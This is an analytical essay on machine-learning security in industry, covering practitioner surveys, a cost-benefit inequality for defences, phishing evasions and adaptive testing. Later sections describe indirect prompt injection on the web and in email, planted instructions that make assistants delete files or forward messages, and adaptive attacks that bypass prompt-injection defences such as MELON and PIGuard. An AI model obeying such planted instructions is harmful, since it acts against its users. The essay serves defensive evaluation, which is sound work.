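*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. Twenty-four (17%) said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems or workflows, but only five described an attack on the machine learning itself. Two of those five involved errors by self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them deliberately. In a clearer case, a company relied on a partner's employees to label its training data, and they stalled or sabotaged the labelling because they felt threatened by automation. Most of the other 19 reports concerned data breaches and ordinary hacking, or were too vague to classify.

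Low numbers like these are reassuring only if people would have noticed an attack. In a later survey, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked practitioners to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice one. The answers clustered so closely around 50 that the researchers could not use them.

That later survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, covered 271 practitioners and gives the best estimate of how many systems outsiders could attack. About 35% said that outsiders had enough access for an evasion attack that doesn't require seeing inside the model, and 4% described the access that the strongest attacks assume. A quarter gave outsiders no access to the data, the model or its outputs. Grosse and colleagues suggest that this limited exposure may partly explain why people report so few incidents. But another quarter skipped at least one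 question about access, and practitioners can report only the access they know about.

Access alone doesn't make a system worth attacking, so fewer than a third of these teams may have had a serious problem. Still, 16% put no limit on the number of queries, although a limit is easy to add. Teams with more security knowledge were not noticeably stricter about access. This suggests that business needs determined who could reach the model and that security had little influence.

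Practitioners in the 2022 survey often had good reasons for dismissing a threat. Eleven said attackers could not access the data needed for evasion, and seven doubted that anyone would want to try. But five others dismissed evasion by talking about their training data, which evasion does not alter, so their reasons don't show whether their systems are safe from it.

Grosse and colleagues also found more protective measures in organisations that had already experienced a circumvention, expected an attack or had more experience of running models. Companies may be responding sensibly to risk, but their precautions may also have helped them discover attacks. The measures included general precautions such as documentation and incident response plans, and a company with such a plan is more likely to notice when someone circumvents its system.

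The 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed are better evidence against the view that companies were reasonable to neglect their defences. They don't refute it, because Kumar and colleagues do not say what most of the models did or who could access them. Even in a sensitive place such as a hospital, an attacker may have no interest in a model that forecasts demand for beds.

A fairer test would start with products that outsiders can reach and have a reason to fool, such as fraud detectors, identity checks and assistants that read email. Researchers would interview the developers and security staff and ask for the threat model, the latest adversarial test and the name of the person who reads the alerts. They would then ask the same of teams that make sales forecasts. Companies would be directing their effort sensibly if only the exposed teams could answer, but the chain of causes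 that Mink and colleagues describe would be a serious problem if those teams could not answer either. Researchers would also have to separate teams that had considered and rejected a defence from teams that had never considered one.

### After the arrival of chatbots

These studies provide little evidence about products built on language models. Most of the interviewees and respondents built predictive models, and in 2023 Grosse and colleagues excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Companies with a public chatbot also can't rely on restricted access, one of the most common reasons for feeling safe, because anyone who can use the chatbot can try to attack it.

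Red-team testing has spread. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues could name only Facebook as having an AI red team. In 2025 Ren, Cheon and Li, in *Organization Matters*, listed Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the companies using red teams for generative AI, which produces text or images. They interviewed 17 people in China who did this work or worked closely with it, some of them at independent testing firms. More than half had been doing it for less than a year.

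Ren and colleagues report continued resistance and inertia inside organisations, and risks to vulnerable users that nobody saw until after release. They chose interviewees for their involvement in red teaming, so the interviews can't show how many companies do no red teaming. These red teams also looked for harmful output that ordinary users might encounter, so their task was wider than stopping attackers.

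The quality of the testing is also unclear. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a field that has not agreed on what a red team should cover or how to judge its work, and raises the concern that some red teaming is done for show. Companies often keep the work confidential, as *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) points out. That study interviewed 22 people, including students, whose published work is much easier for outsiders to examine than a company's internal tests.

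Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed industry professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. Respondents educated in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while an education in machine learning made no clear difference. The survey had only 12 respondents, some recruited at a conference in 2023, so it can't show whether companies have improved.

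Monitoring seems to have made less progress than testing. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on practitioner workshops and a literature review. NIST considers the field fragmented, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* (2026). In its own summary, NIST (2026) lists how often to monitor as an open question. The report covers monitoring in general, and watching for attackers is only part of that.

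Developers of large language models have therefore probably heard of adversarial testing by now. Many more companies build products on those models, and the interviews don't show how many of these companies test or monitor them.

### Remedies, and whether anyone has tried them

Mink and colleagues want each company to make someone clearly responsible for dealing with attacks on its models, and to support "champions" within machine-learning teams, enthusiasts who get their colleagues to take security seriously. They also want universities to cover attacks and defences in introductory courses, and popular software libraries to include defences that take little effort to use. They do not tell companies to install particular defences, partly because attackers may soon find a way round them.

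Like them, Kumar and colleagues recommend building security checks into each stage of development. They use as a model Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, a set of steps that programmers follow to find security flaws before release. They report that after Microsoft introduced it, the number of known vulnerabilities fell by 45% from Windows XP to Windows Vista, and by 91% from one version of its database software to the next. These figures come from Microsoft's own staff and compare products that also changed in other ways. They also concern ordinary software, which is easier to patch than a trained model.

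The evidence for champions also comes from ordinary software teams. Neither group of researchers reports a trial in which a company adopted one of these measures for its machine-learning systems and then checked whether it tested its defences more often or caught more attacks.

Making tools available is not enough. None of the 21 people Mink and colleagues interviewed knew of any toolkits for testing models against attacks, although several free ones already existed. The research organisation MITRE now maintains a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning, called ATLAS, as Kumar and colleagues had recommended, but it helps only the people who consult it.

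Kakkad and colleagues tried out training on students at Carnegie Mellon University, using two security puzzles they had built in which players poison a model's training data. They concluded that the puzzles were good at getting students interested. That finding doesn't show whether the students will later test their employers' models.

Towards the end of their interviews, Mink and colleagues explained adversarial machine learning and gave examples. Some interviewees wanted to learn more, while others still thought it had nothing to do with their work. Several misunderstood who could carry out an attack or what would stop one, and only a detailed discussion corrected them. Adding a page on adversarial attacks to the annual password course would probably leave many people with the same misunderstandings.

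The most practical suggestion for companies that can't afford specialists is to start with light monitoring of the queries a model receives. This need not make the model less accurate, though the company would have to protect its users' privacy. After a few months, the company would have some evidence about whether anyone was attacking the model. Few of the people in these studies had such evidence when they decided not to defend their models.

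## Deciding whether a defence is needed

A defence is worth deploying when the losses it prevents exceed the cost of building, running and maintaining it, plus the harm its false positives do. Justifying a defence requires showing this and also that the defended system is safe enough to run. A company might show the latter with a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is below a stated level.

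Over one year, the condition is:

s × N × L > C + F × h

N is the number of attacks that would succeed without the defence, L is the average loss from each, and s is the share of these attacks that the defence prevents. C is the yearly cost of the defence, including part of the cost of building it. F is the number of false positives per year, and h is the average harm from each.

Suppose a company suffers 20 successful attacks a year, and each costs it $50,000. (The numbers here are invented.) A filter that stops 60% of the attacks saves $600,000. It costs $150,000 a year to run, and it blocks 5,000 harmless inputs at an average cost of $20 each, which adds $100,000. The net gain is $350,000 a year.

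Now suppose attackers work out how the filter operates, and it then stops only 10% of attacks. It saves $100,000 a year but costs $250,000, so the company loses $150,000 a year by keeping it. The filter must stop 25% of attacks to break even. If it stops 60% until attackers adapt and 10% afterwards, the 60% rate must last a little over three and a half months for the filter to pay for itself in its first year. A test on the day of release would measure the 60% rate but not how long it will last.

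False positives can matter just as much. This filter blocks about 417 harmless inputs for every attack it stops. If each false positive cost $100, perhaps because some customers left, the filter would lose $50,000 a year even though it stopped 60% of attacks.

The company should also compare the filter with alternatives. Suppose a limit on the number of queries costs $20,000 a year and stops 40% of attacks. Its net gain is $380,000, slightly more than the filter's. With the limit in place, 12 attacks a year still succeed. If the filter stops 60% of those, it prevents another $360,000 of losses and is still worth its $250,000. But the filter and the limit may stop mostly the same attacks. If the filter stops only 4 of the remaining 12, it prevents $200,000 of losses and the company is better off without it.

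Some security companies think this way. In a Twitter exchange in July 2022, which Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at Sophos, asked why he should prioritise adversarial examples when many more common attacks already got past detectors. He added that computing an adversarial example costs a criminal little compared with building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no recognisable mark in common. Battista Biggio, a well-known researcher in the field, replied that the research still helps raise attackers' costs, and that people should know when a model hasn't learned what they expected it to learn.

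Apruzzese and colleagues think both men had a point, because they had different attackers in mind. Berlin meant large-scale attacks, while many research papers assume a subtle attacker with a particular target. In the inequality, Berlin's attackers have a large N. The subtle attacker has a small N but may have a very large L, which a company that only counts attacks would overlook.

### Whose losses count

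Whether a defence is needed also depends on whose losses are counted. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of a company that sells malware detectors. An attacker evades the detector, infects a customer's computers and demands a ransom. If the customer pays, it loses the money, but the seller usually loses very little, because the contract protects it when the product fails. If the contract doesn't, an insurer may cover the loss. If the customer refuses to pay, the seller may earn money by helping to recover the data.

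So L could be a million dollars for the customer and close to zero for the seller. The seller might correctly conclude that a better defence would not pay for itself, even though its customers would have paid for one. The seller has some reason to care because the losses could damage its reputation, but probably less than if it bore them in full. False positives can also harm outsiders, such as a job applicant whose email ends up in an employer's spam folder.

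An average loss also doesn't show how large a single loss could be. A $10 million attack once every ten years averages $1 million a year, the same as 20 attacks a year at $50,000 each. A small company could survive the frequent small attacks but go bankrupt from the large one, so it may reasonably spend more than the inequality justifies to avoid a rare disaster.

### What phishers did in July 2022

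N is usually the hardest number to find. Apruzzese and colleagues began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures as of August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then examined the logs of the commercial phishing detector that had trouble with blurred logos, considering only pages that imitated the 40 websites phishers copied most often. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs in July 2022 and was uncertain about 9,174 of them, which it passed to human analysts. Two of the researchers independently searched the screenshots for possible adversarial examples, stopping when they had 100, after about 4,600 screenshots. The screenshots they discarded were merely unlike the detector's training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

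The phishers' methods were basic. Besides the blurred and cropped logos, 25 of the 100 pages changed the style of the company's name, 16 left the name out and 13 had no logo. Others stretched the logo, repeated the login form or misspelled a word such as "password". Some pages combined several tricks. Many of the tricks stop software from reading the text in a picture, something phishers have done for decades. Most would take a few minutes with an image editor.

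The 100 pages were about 2% of those the researchers inspected. If the other half of the uncertain pages were similar, there were about 200 possible evasions in the month, a tiny fraction of everything the detector analysed. This figure is not an estimate of N, because a page that evaded the detector completely would have received a confident "harmless" verdict and never reached the analysts. The study therefore covers only partial evasions. Counting the complete ones would require checking a sample of the pages the detector allowed, or collecting reports from people whose passwords were stolen.

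The study is more useful for choosing between defences. Training a model to resist tiny changes in a logo's pixels does not help it detect a phishing page with no logo. To catch these pages, a company would do better to check other evidence, such as the page's address or whether it asks for a password.

### What an attack costs the attacker

An attacker makes a similar calculation, and will usually attack only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. A defence that can be beaten can therefore still reduce losses if it makes attacks too expensive to be worthwhile.

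Apruzzese and colleagues want developers to start by comparing what an attacker would gain with what the attack would cost, which gives a rough likelihood of attack. Likelihood and damage together give the risk, which the developer then weighs against the cost of a defence. A cheap defence against a high risk is worth building, an expensive defence against a low risk isn't, and the other combinations are a "maybe". Apruzzese and colleagues describe the aim as paying x to avoid paying y, where y is much larger than x. Strictly, y only has to be larger, but a wide margin is sensible when both numbers are guesses.

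Researchers often measure an attacker's effort by counting queries to the model, but a 2021 contest showed that this can be misleading. Contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors by changing the pages' code without changing how the pages looked. Each detector returned a probability that a page was phishing, and a probability below 0.1 counted as an evasion. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, so they were ranked by number of queries. The winners used 320, and the other three teams used 343, 608 and 9,982.

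By this measure, the winning attack took about half as much effort as the third-place attack. But the third-place entrant was one person who finished on day 12, while the winners were two researchers from the security company Kaspersky who finished on day 42, the last day of the contest. Apruzzese and colleagues call this an eightfold difference in time, although two people working for 42 days is 84 person-days, which is seven times 12. The true difference may be much smaller, because the winners made their first submission on day 31 and nobody recorded how much work they had done before that. If they only started then, they spent at most 24 person-days, about twice as much as the third-place entrant.

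The scoring rules encouraged this. The winners had planned to train their own copy of the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped this plan after seeing the low query counts on the public leaderboard. The fourth-place team probably automated its 9,982 queries and spent little human time on them. A phisher with no query limit would be foolish to spend weeks saving a few hundred queries. A limit of 500 would have stopped the third-place and fourth-place attacks as they were carried out, but two teams showed that a patient expert could succeed within it. The limit would help the company by forcing extra work on attackers, which a query count doesn't measure.

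The value of s can depend heavily on who is attacking, as an earlier contest in the same series showed in 2020. Some contestants submitted malware detectors, and others then altered 50 pieces of malware to get past them. The best detector stopped 77% of the malware that the attackers submitted, but the winning attackers got all of theirs past every detector by hiding it inside another program. In the invented example, a filter that stops 77% of attacks gains the company $520,000 a year. If every attacker copied the winners, the company would lose $250,000 a year by using the same filter.

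### "We have seen no attacks"

Companies often go without a defence because nobody seems to be attacking them. This is sometimes a good reason. If a successful attack would empty a bank account, three years without missing money is real evidence that attacks are rare. Alarming forecasts can also be wrong. In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. Nothing Apruzzese and colleagues found in 2022 suggests that this happened, and a company that bought defences because of the forecast may well have wasted its money.

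Seeing no attacks is weak evidence that none happened unless the company would probably have noticed them. Suppose 20 attacks succeed in a year and the company has a 5% chance of noticing each one, independently of the others. The chance that it misses all of them is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If it had a 50% chance of noticing each attack, the chance of missing all 20 would be less than one in a million.

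Companies may also find attacks without recognising them as adversarial. A phisher could have produced a blurred logo by trying 50 versions, by copying a poor-quality picture, or by running a program that used a model's gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues say that the only way to be certain is to ask the attacker, and they call for better forensic methods. A company that counts only proven adversarial examples will count almost none. For the inequality, N includes any page that got past the detector and collected passwords, however the phisher made it.

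The number of attacks can also change quickly, because attackers tend to use the easiest method that works. Phishers may not have used gradient-based attacks because blurring a logo was enough. If the detector learns to read blurred logos, they will try something else, and a more technical attack may become worth the effort. Publishing a tool can also make an attack easier, so that something that takes an expert 12 days may take a beginner a few minutes.

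A company that can't estimate N can still work out how large N would have to be to justify the filter. With the invented figures, the filter pays for itself if it prevents more than $250,000 of losses. At 60% effectiveness and $50,000 per attack, N would have to be at least nine successful attacks a year. The staff may have no idea whether the true number is 2 or 200, but it is easier to investigate whether there could be nine that they don't know about.

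### Prompt injection on the public web

Apruzzese and colleagues reported in 2022 that companies gave defences against adversarial machine learning a low priority because attackers were using simple tricks. Prompt injection weakens that reasoning because it is a simple trick that attacks the model itself. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page by typing a sentence in plain English, which requires no gradients and hardly any expertise.

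In April 2026 Google published a study of how often indirect prompt injection occurs on the web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the researchers used an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. They concentrated on static sites such as blogs and forums and left out social media. SecurityWeek reports that they searched for known patterns of prompt injection, then used the Gemini model and human reviewers to remove the many false positives. Google says most of the injections it found in web content were educational material, such as research papers and articles explaining the attack.

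Some of the remaining pages told an AI assistant to delete all the files on its user's computer, which Google thought was unlikely to work. Extracts in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* describe mostly individual website owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks, and who didn't use the advanced methods in recent research. But the number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The number would triple in a year at that rate, though three months is too short to establish a trend. The percentage also doesn't show how common the pages are.

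The scan found attempts, but it could not show how many assistants followed the instructions or how much this harmed their users. Like the phishing logs, it would miss new kinds of attack because it searched for known patterns. It also covered only public pages, where an attacker has to wait for an assistant to visit. Someone who wants a particular company's data would be more likely to send an email, as in the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers demonstrated in 2025.

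The old conclusion still seems right for an assistant that only summarises public web pages and can't take any action. A prank will usually just produce a bad summary, so the company can reasonably wait before paying for an elaborate defence. L is much larger for an assistant that can make payments. If one hijacked assistant could cost the company $2 million, and a filter has the same costs and effectiveness as before, the filter is worth having even if it faces only one otherwise successful attack every four or five years. A scan that finds mostly pranks can't rule out attacks at that rate. The company might still do better to require a person to approve each payment, which could cost less than the filter and would also help against injections that nobody has seen before.

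### Ranking threats with a questionnaire

Few companies have anyone who could estimate these numbers for every possible attack. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) offers a tool for people who know their own system but not adversarial machine learning. The system's owner answers 33 questions with one attacker in mind, such as a customer or an employee, and the tool returns a ranked list of threats.

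Eleven of the questions are about damage, such as how bad it would be if an attacker could copy the model. Eighteen are about how easy an attack would be, such as whether the attacker can submit inputs, see the model's scores or tamper with its training data. The last four are about the system itself. ChatGPT rewrites the questions to suit the product, so the owner of a system that ranks customer reviews reads about "reviews" instead of "inputs".

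The tool then calculates a score from 0 to 10 for each type of attack:

score = likelihood × impact × 10

The tool calculates the likelihood of a digital attack by multiplying its feasibility by its success rate. To get feasibility from the owner's answers, it multiplies the scores for everything the attack requires, then rescales the results to run from 0 to 1. An attack with many difficult requirements therefore gets a low feasibility. If an attack can also be carried out physically, such as by putting a sticker on a road sign, the tool calculates a second likelihood and combines the two. Some answers rule out an attack altogether. For example, an attack that needs the model's output scores gets zero if the attacker can see only the model's decisions.

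Shapira and colleagues took the attacks' success rates from papers in well-known conferences and journals, using GPT-4o, a language model, to extract them. The tool looks for attacks on similar systems. If it finds no exact match, it uses less similar ones and gives them less weight.

In one example, the system ranks reviews on a shopping site, and the attacker can post reviews while posing as a buyer. The top threat, with a score of 5.984, was an attacker who posts many versions of a review and watches which ones appear near the top of the page. The second, at 5.593, was an attacker who trains a substitute model on public reviews and practises on it. Slowing the system down and copying the model both scored below 3. This order is plausible, and the owners agreed with it. They were less worried about delays because somebody would quickly notice them.

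Shapira and colleagues tested the tool on six real systems, including an email malware detector and a system for directing mobile network traffic. They asked people who worked on each system whether the top-ranked threats were the most serious. Three experts in adversarial machine learning discussed the results and rated the rankings' accuracy 9 out of 10 on average.

The owners' and experts' agreement is weak evidence that the tool's rankings are right, because they had already seen its answers when they gave their opinions, and it is easy to agree with a sensible-looking list. Asking the experts to rank the threats before seeing the tool's list would have been a harder test. Nobody compared the rankings with past attacks.

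The success rates are also doubtful. When Shapira and colleagues checked 50 of the extracted records by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8. A bigger problem is that researchers are more likely to publish an attack that works than one that fails, so the published rates are probably higher than the rates for attacks on a real product. Over half of the papers were about computer vision, and these are not much help to the owner of a malware detector.

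Some of the formulas also need correcting. Shapira and colleagues say that impact should rise with the severity of the damage, but their printed formula makes it fall. Subtracting the result from 1 would fix this, and may be what they intended. They also estimate the benefit of a defence by multiplying the old score by the attack's success rate after adversarial training, although the old score already includes the success rate from before. If training reduces an attack's success rate from 60% to 30%, the score should halve, but this method cuts it by 70%. In the shopping example, the top threat's score falls from 5.984 to 1.795, which probably makes the defence look better than it is.

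Even with better formulas, the scores could not be used directly in the inequality. None of the 33 questions covers how often attacks happen or what the attacker stands to gain. The rescaling also seems to compare each attack only with other attacks on the same system. If so, the easiest attack gets the highest feasibility even when it is very difficult, and a score of 6 for one product may not mean the same danger as a 6 for another. The scores also don't measure money, so a company could use the list to decide which threats to investigate first, but it would have to estimate the losses and the cost of a defence itself.

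The list may also leave out jailbreaks and prompt injection, which could be the threats that matter most to a company with an AI assistant. The terms Shapira and colleagues used to search for papers cover evasion, poisoning and several privacy attacks, but not these two.

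## Validation: testing against attackers who adapt

A filter's value depends on the share of attacks it stops. Companies usually estimate that share with a static test set, a fixed collection of known attacks. The estimate is accurate only if future attackers behave like the people who wrote the collection, but an attacker who sees one phrasing fail will try another. Validation therefore has to estimate how a defence performs against the best attack an attacker could find.

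### Average and worst-case performance

An attacker might want an email assistant to forward a contract, delete a message or do something else its user never asked for. Call each of these a goal, g. Let win(a, g) be 1 if attack a achieves goal g despite the defence, and 0 if it doesn't. S is the static test set, and T is the set of all attacks that the threat model allows. Then:

static success rate = average over g of [average over a in S of win(a, g)]

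worst-case success rate = average over g of [maximum over a in T of win(a, g)]

A robust defence has a low worst-case success rate. Suppose S contains 50 phrasings for each of ten goals, and exactly one phrasing works for each goal. The static success rate is 2%. An attacker who finds the right phrasings achieves every goal, so the worst-case rate is 100%.

If the threat model allows every attack in S, the worst-case rate can't be lower than the static rate. A static test can therefore show that a defence is weak, but not that it is strong. Calculating the worst-case rate exactly is usually impossible, because T contains far more attacks than anyone could try. As Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate an average, but not a maximum. A tester can only search for good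 attacks, and the best one found gives a lower limit on the worst-case rate.

### What 1,000 failed attacks can show

Suppose a company draws 1,000 attacks at random from a very large collection, and its filter stops them all. If each attack had a chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

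(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives 1000 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/1000, or 0.3%. In general, the upper bound after n trials without a success is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The bound applies to attacks drawn at random, but real attackers choose theirs. Suppose 100 of a million possible phrasings beat the filter. A random phrasing then succeeds 0.01% of the time, well within the bound, and a test of 1,000 random phrasings has about a 90% chance of missing all 100. But an attacker who finds one of them can send it to every customer and succeed each time, even though the bound is correct.

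A bigger random test doesn't help much. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, but someone looking for one might find it quickly.

Static test sets often don't satisfy the rule's assumptions. If a company produces 1,000 emails from 20 templates, and emails from the same template always succeed or fail together, it has effectively run only 20 trials, and the upper bound is about 14%.

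The rule works much better for false positives, because people sending ordinary email aren't trying to get it blocked. If a filter lets through all 1,000 harmless emails in a random sample, the company can be fairly confident that the filter blocks fewer than 0.3% of them overall. With a million harmless emails a day, it could still block about 3,000 a day.

### What happened with image classifiers

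Carlini and colleagues wrote their guide because researchers had quickly broken most published defences against adversarial examples. Half of it sets out principles, and the other half is a checklist of common mistakes. They ask defenders to state a threat model, because without one, no experiment could disprove a claim of robustness. The threat model should normally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a small secret, like a password, if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system.

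The defenders should then try as hard as they can to break their own defence with adaptive attacks. Running well-known attacks with default settings isn't enough, because people developed those attacks against earlier defences. The guide also limits which attacks can disprove a defence's claim. If a defence claims to resist only small changes to a picture, someone who beats it with a large change has learned something useful but hasn't disproved the claim.

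According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), almost no defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. To find out whether these tests were adequate, Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences, each illustrating a different idea, from three leading machine-learning conferences. They reduced every model's accuracy under attack well below the published figure, and in most cases the defended model did no better than an undefended one.

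The original researchers had often reused an adaptive attack that worked on an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others had set the attack to maximise a quantity that didn't correspond to fooling the model, so even a perfect search could have failed. One defence, k-Winners Take All, masks the gradient by keeping only the largest values in each layer of a neural network and setting the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the picture make the output change abruptly. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks using only a model's outputs sometimes work where gradient-based attacks fail.

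Tramèr and colleagues didn't pick the 13 defences at random, so their study doesn't show that every defence of the period was weak. But they chose the defences before knowing the results and contacted the researchers behind each one. All but one group, which didn't reply, accepted that the attacks worked. The new attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. No single attack would have beaten all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing can't be fully automated.

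### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers began working on language models, they largely went back to static tests. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports attack success rates above 90% against most of these defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

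The team used four kinds of adaptive attack. The first followed gradients, and the second trained a language model by rewarding it for successful attacks. The third used a language model to rewrite earlier attempts repeatedly, based on how well they had worked. The fourth was a public contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the team chose the automated attack that seemed most likely to beat it, and they checked by hand that the successes were real.

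Seven of the defences protect an assistant from prompt injection without retraining it. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are filters. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if it takes the same action again, since the user's request probably didn't prompt the action. Nasr and colleagues tested all seven on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant uses tools such as email and reads text containing planted instructions. The table gives the results for two models as percentages. "Search" is the attack that rewrites earlier attempts, and the last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed.

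| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

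On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, with or without a defence, while the search attack succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time. A company that tested the seven defences on that model using only the static attack would have concluded that they were all perfect and that it didn't need any of them.

The original near-zero figures depend partly on the choice of model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, even the static attack succeeded against Spotlighting 28% of the time, almost as often as with no defence. Adapting the attack raised its success rate to 99%. PIGuard held up best on this model, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Many companies would find that unacceptable even if the filter stopped every attack.

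The other five defences did no better. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds carefully chosen text to the prompt, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which retrain the model. MetaSecAlign, which also retrains the model, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search attack raised it to 96%. Data Sentinel, which hides a secret word in a test prompt and checks whether the model still repeats it, failed in every case.

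With the Llama 3.3 model, the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did. A company that keeps its defence's design secret may therefore get some extra protection, but much less than it might hope for.

People did better than the software. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people because it treats hundreds of contestants as a single attacker, while the search ran only once. The best contestant who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75%.

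However, most individual submissions failed. In one challenge with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON made a typical attempt about 28 times less likely to work, which would be useful against attackers who give up after a few attempts, but at least one attacker still got through.

Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences, so their figures can't be used to rank all 12. They also left out defences that fix the assistant's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Their study is strong evidence against static testing and the 12 defences, but it doesn't show that every defence fails.

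### Replies and re-tests

The revised version of *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as an initial step and does not claim to have solved prompt injection. It reports that the method resists an adaptive gradient attack better than an earlier method did. That is a fairly mild test. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared automated attacks on a small model and found that search-based attacks succeeded 45.2% of the time, while gradient-based attacks succeeded only 24.1% of the time.

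Chen and colleagues also found that a defence can accidentally get a perfect security score while making the model much less useful. They trained one model on examples in which the planted instruction always came at the end of the text. The model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which was often the user's own request, and it sometimes produced no output. Attack success on AgentDojo fell to 0%, but the model completed only 15.5% of its tasks, compared with 59.8% before training. Varying the position of the planted instruction raised task completion to 84.5% and attack success to only 1.9%, so comparing the two models on security alone would have favoured the worse one.

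An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026) presents a new training method and claims robustness only to static attacks. Its developers also tried an adaptive attack, but for most combinations of model and defence, none of the attempts earned any reward, so the attacking program had nothing to learn from and never improved. The paper leaves those results out and warns that a failed search is not evidence of robustness.

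Cost is another obstacle. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares static and adaptive attacks on several defences, but uses only 40 cases for each model because running every adaptive attack on all the cases would have cost too much.

The largest recent re-test was of the models themselves. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report that static attacks stopped working on leading models in mid-2025. Attacks from a large public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. To test whether the problem was solved, the team built 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants the assistant to take a harmless but unrelated action, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor.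 A group of 16 cooperating AI agents then attacked each scenario, with at most 320 attempts between them.

Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust model, resisting attack in 66 of the 100 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in ten, and three leading models with publicly available weights resisted in one each. Google had switched off its usual protections for its models, so these figures don't describe its products. The harmless goals probably also made the attacks easier, since a model may refuse a dangerous action even after an attacker has misled it. In a smaller test with Google's usual protections on, a different attacking model succeeded against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, using at most 25 queries.

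Measured robustness depended heavily on the choice of attacker. When Kurakin and colleagues used three weaker Gemini models as attackers, Argon resisted all 100 attacks for the first 150 queries. When Argon attacked itself, it resisted 87. A company that had tested only with the weaker attackers would have reported perfect robustness for a defence that a stronger attacker could sometimes defeat.

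### Guarantees for small changes

If no amount of testing can establish the worst case, a defender might try to prove a limit on it. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer, does this for small changes. Suppose the noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives the same answer on at least a share q of all possible noisy copies, where q is more than half. A theorem then guarantees that no change shorter than R can alter the smoothed answer:

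R = σ × z(q)

Here z(q) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share q of the area to its left. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel.

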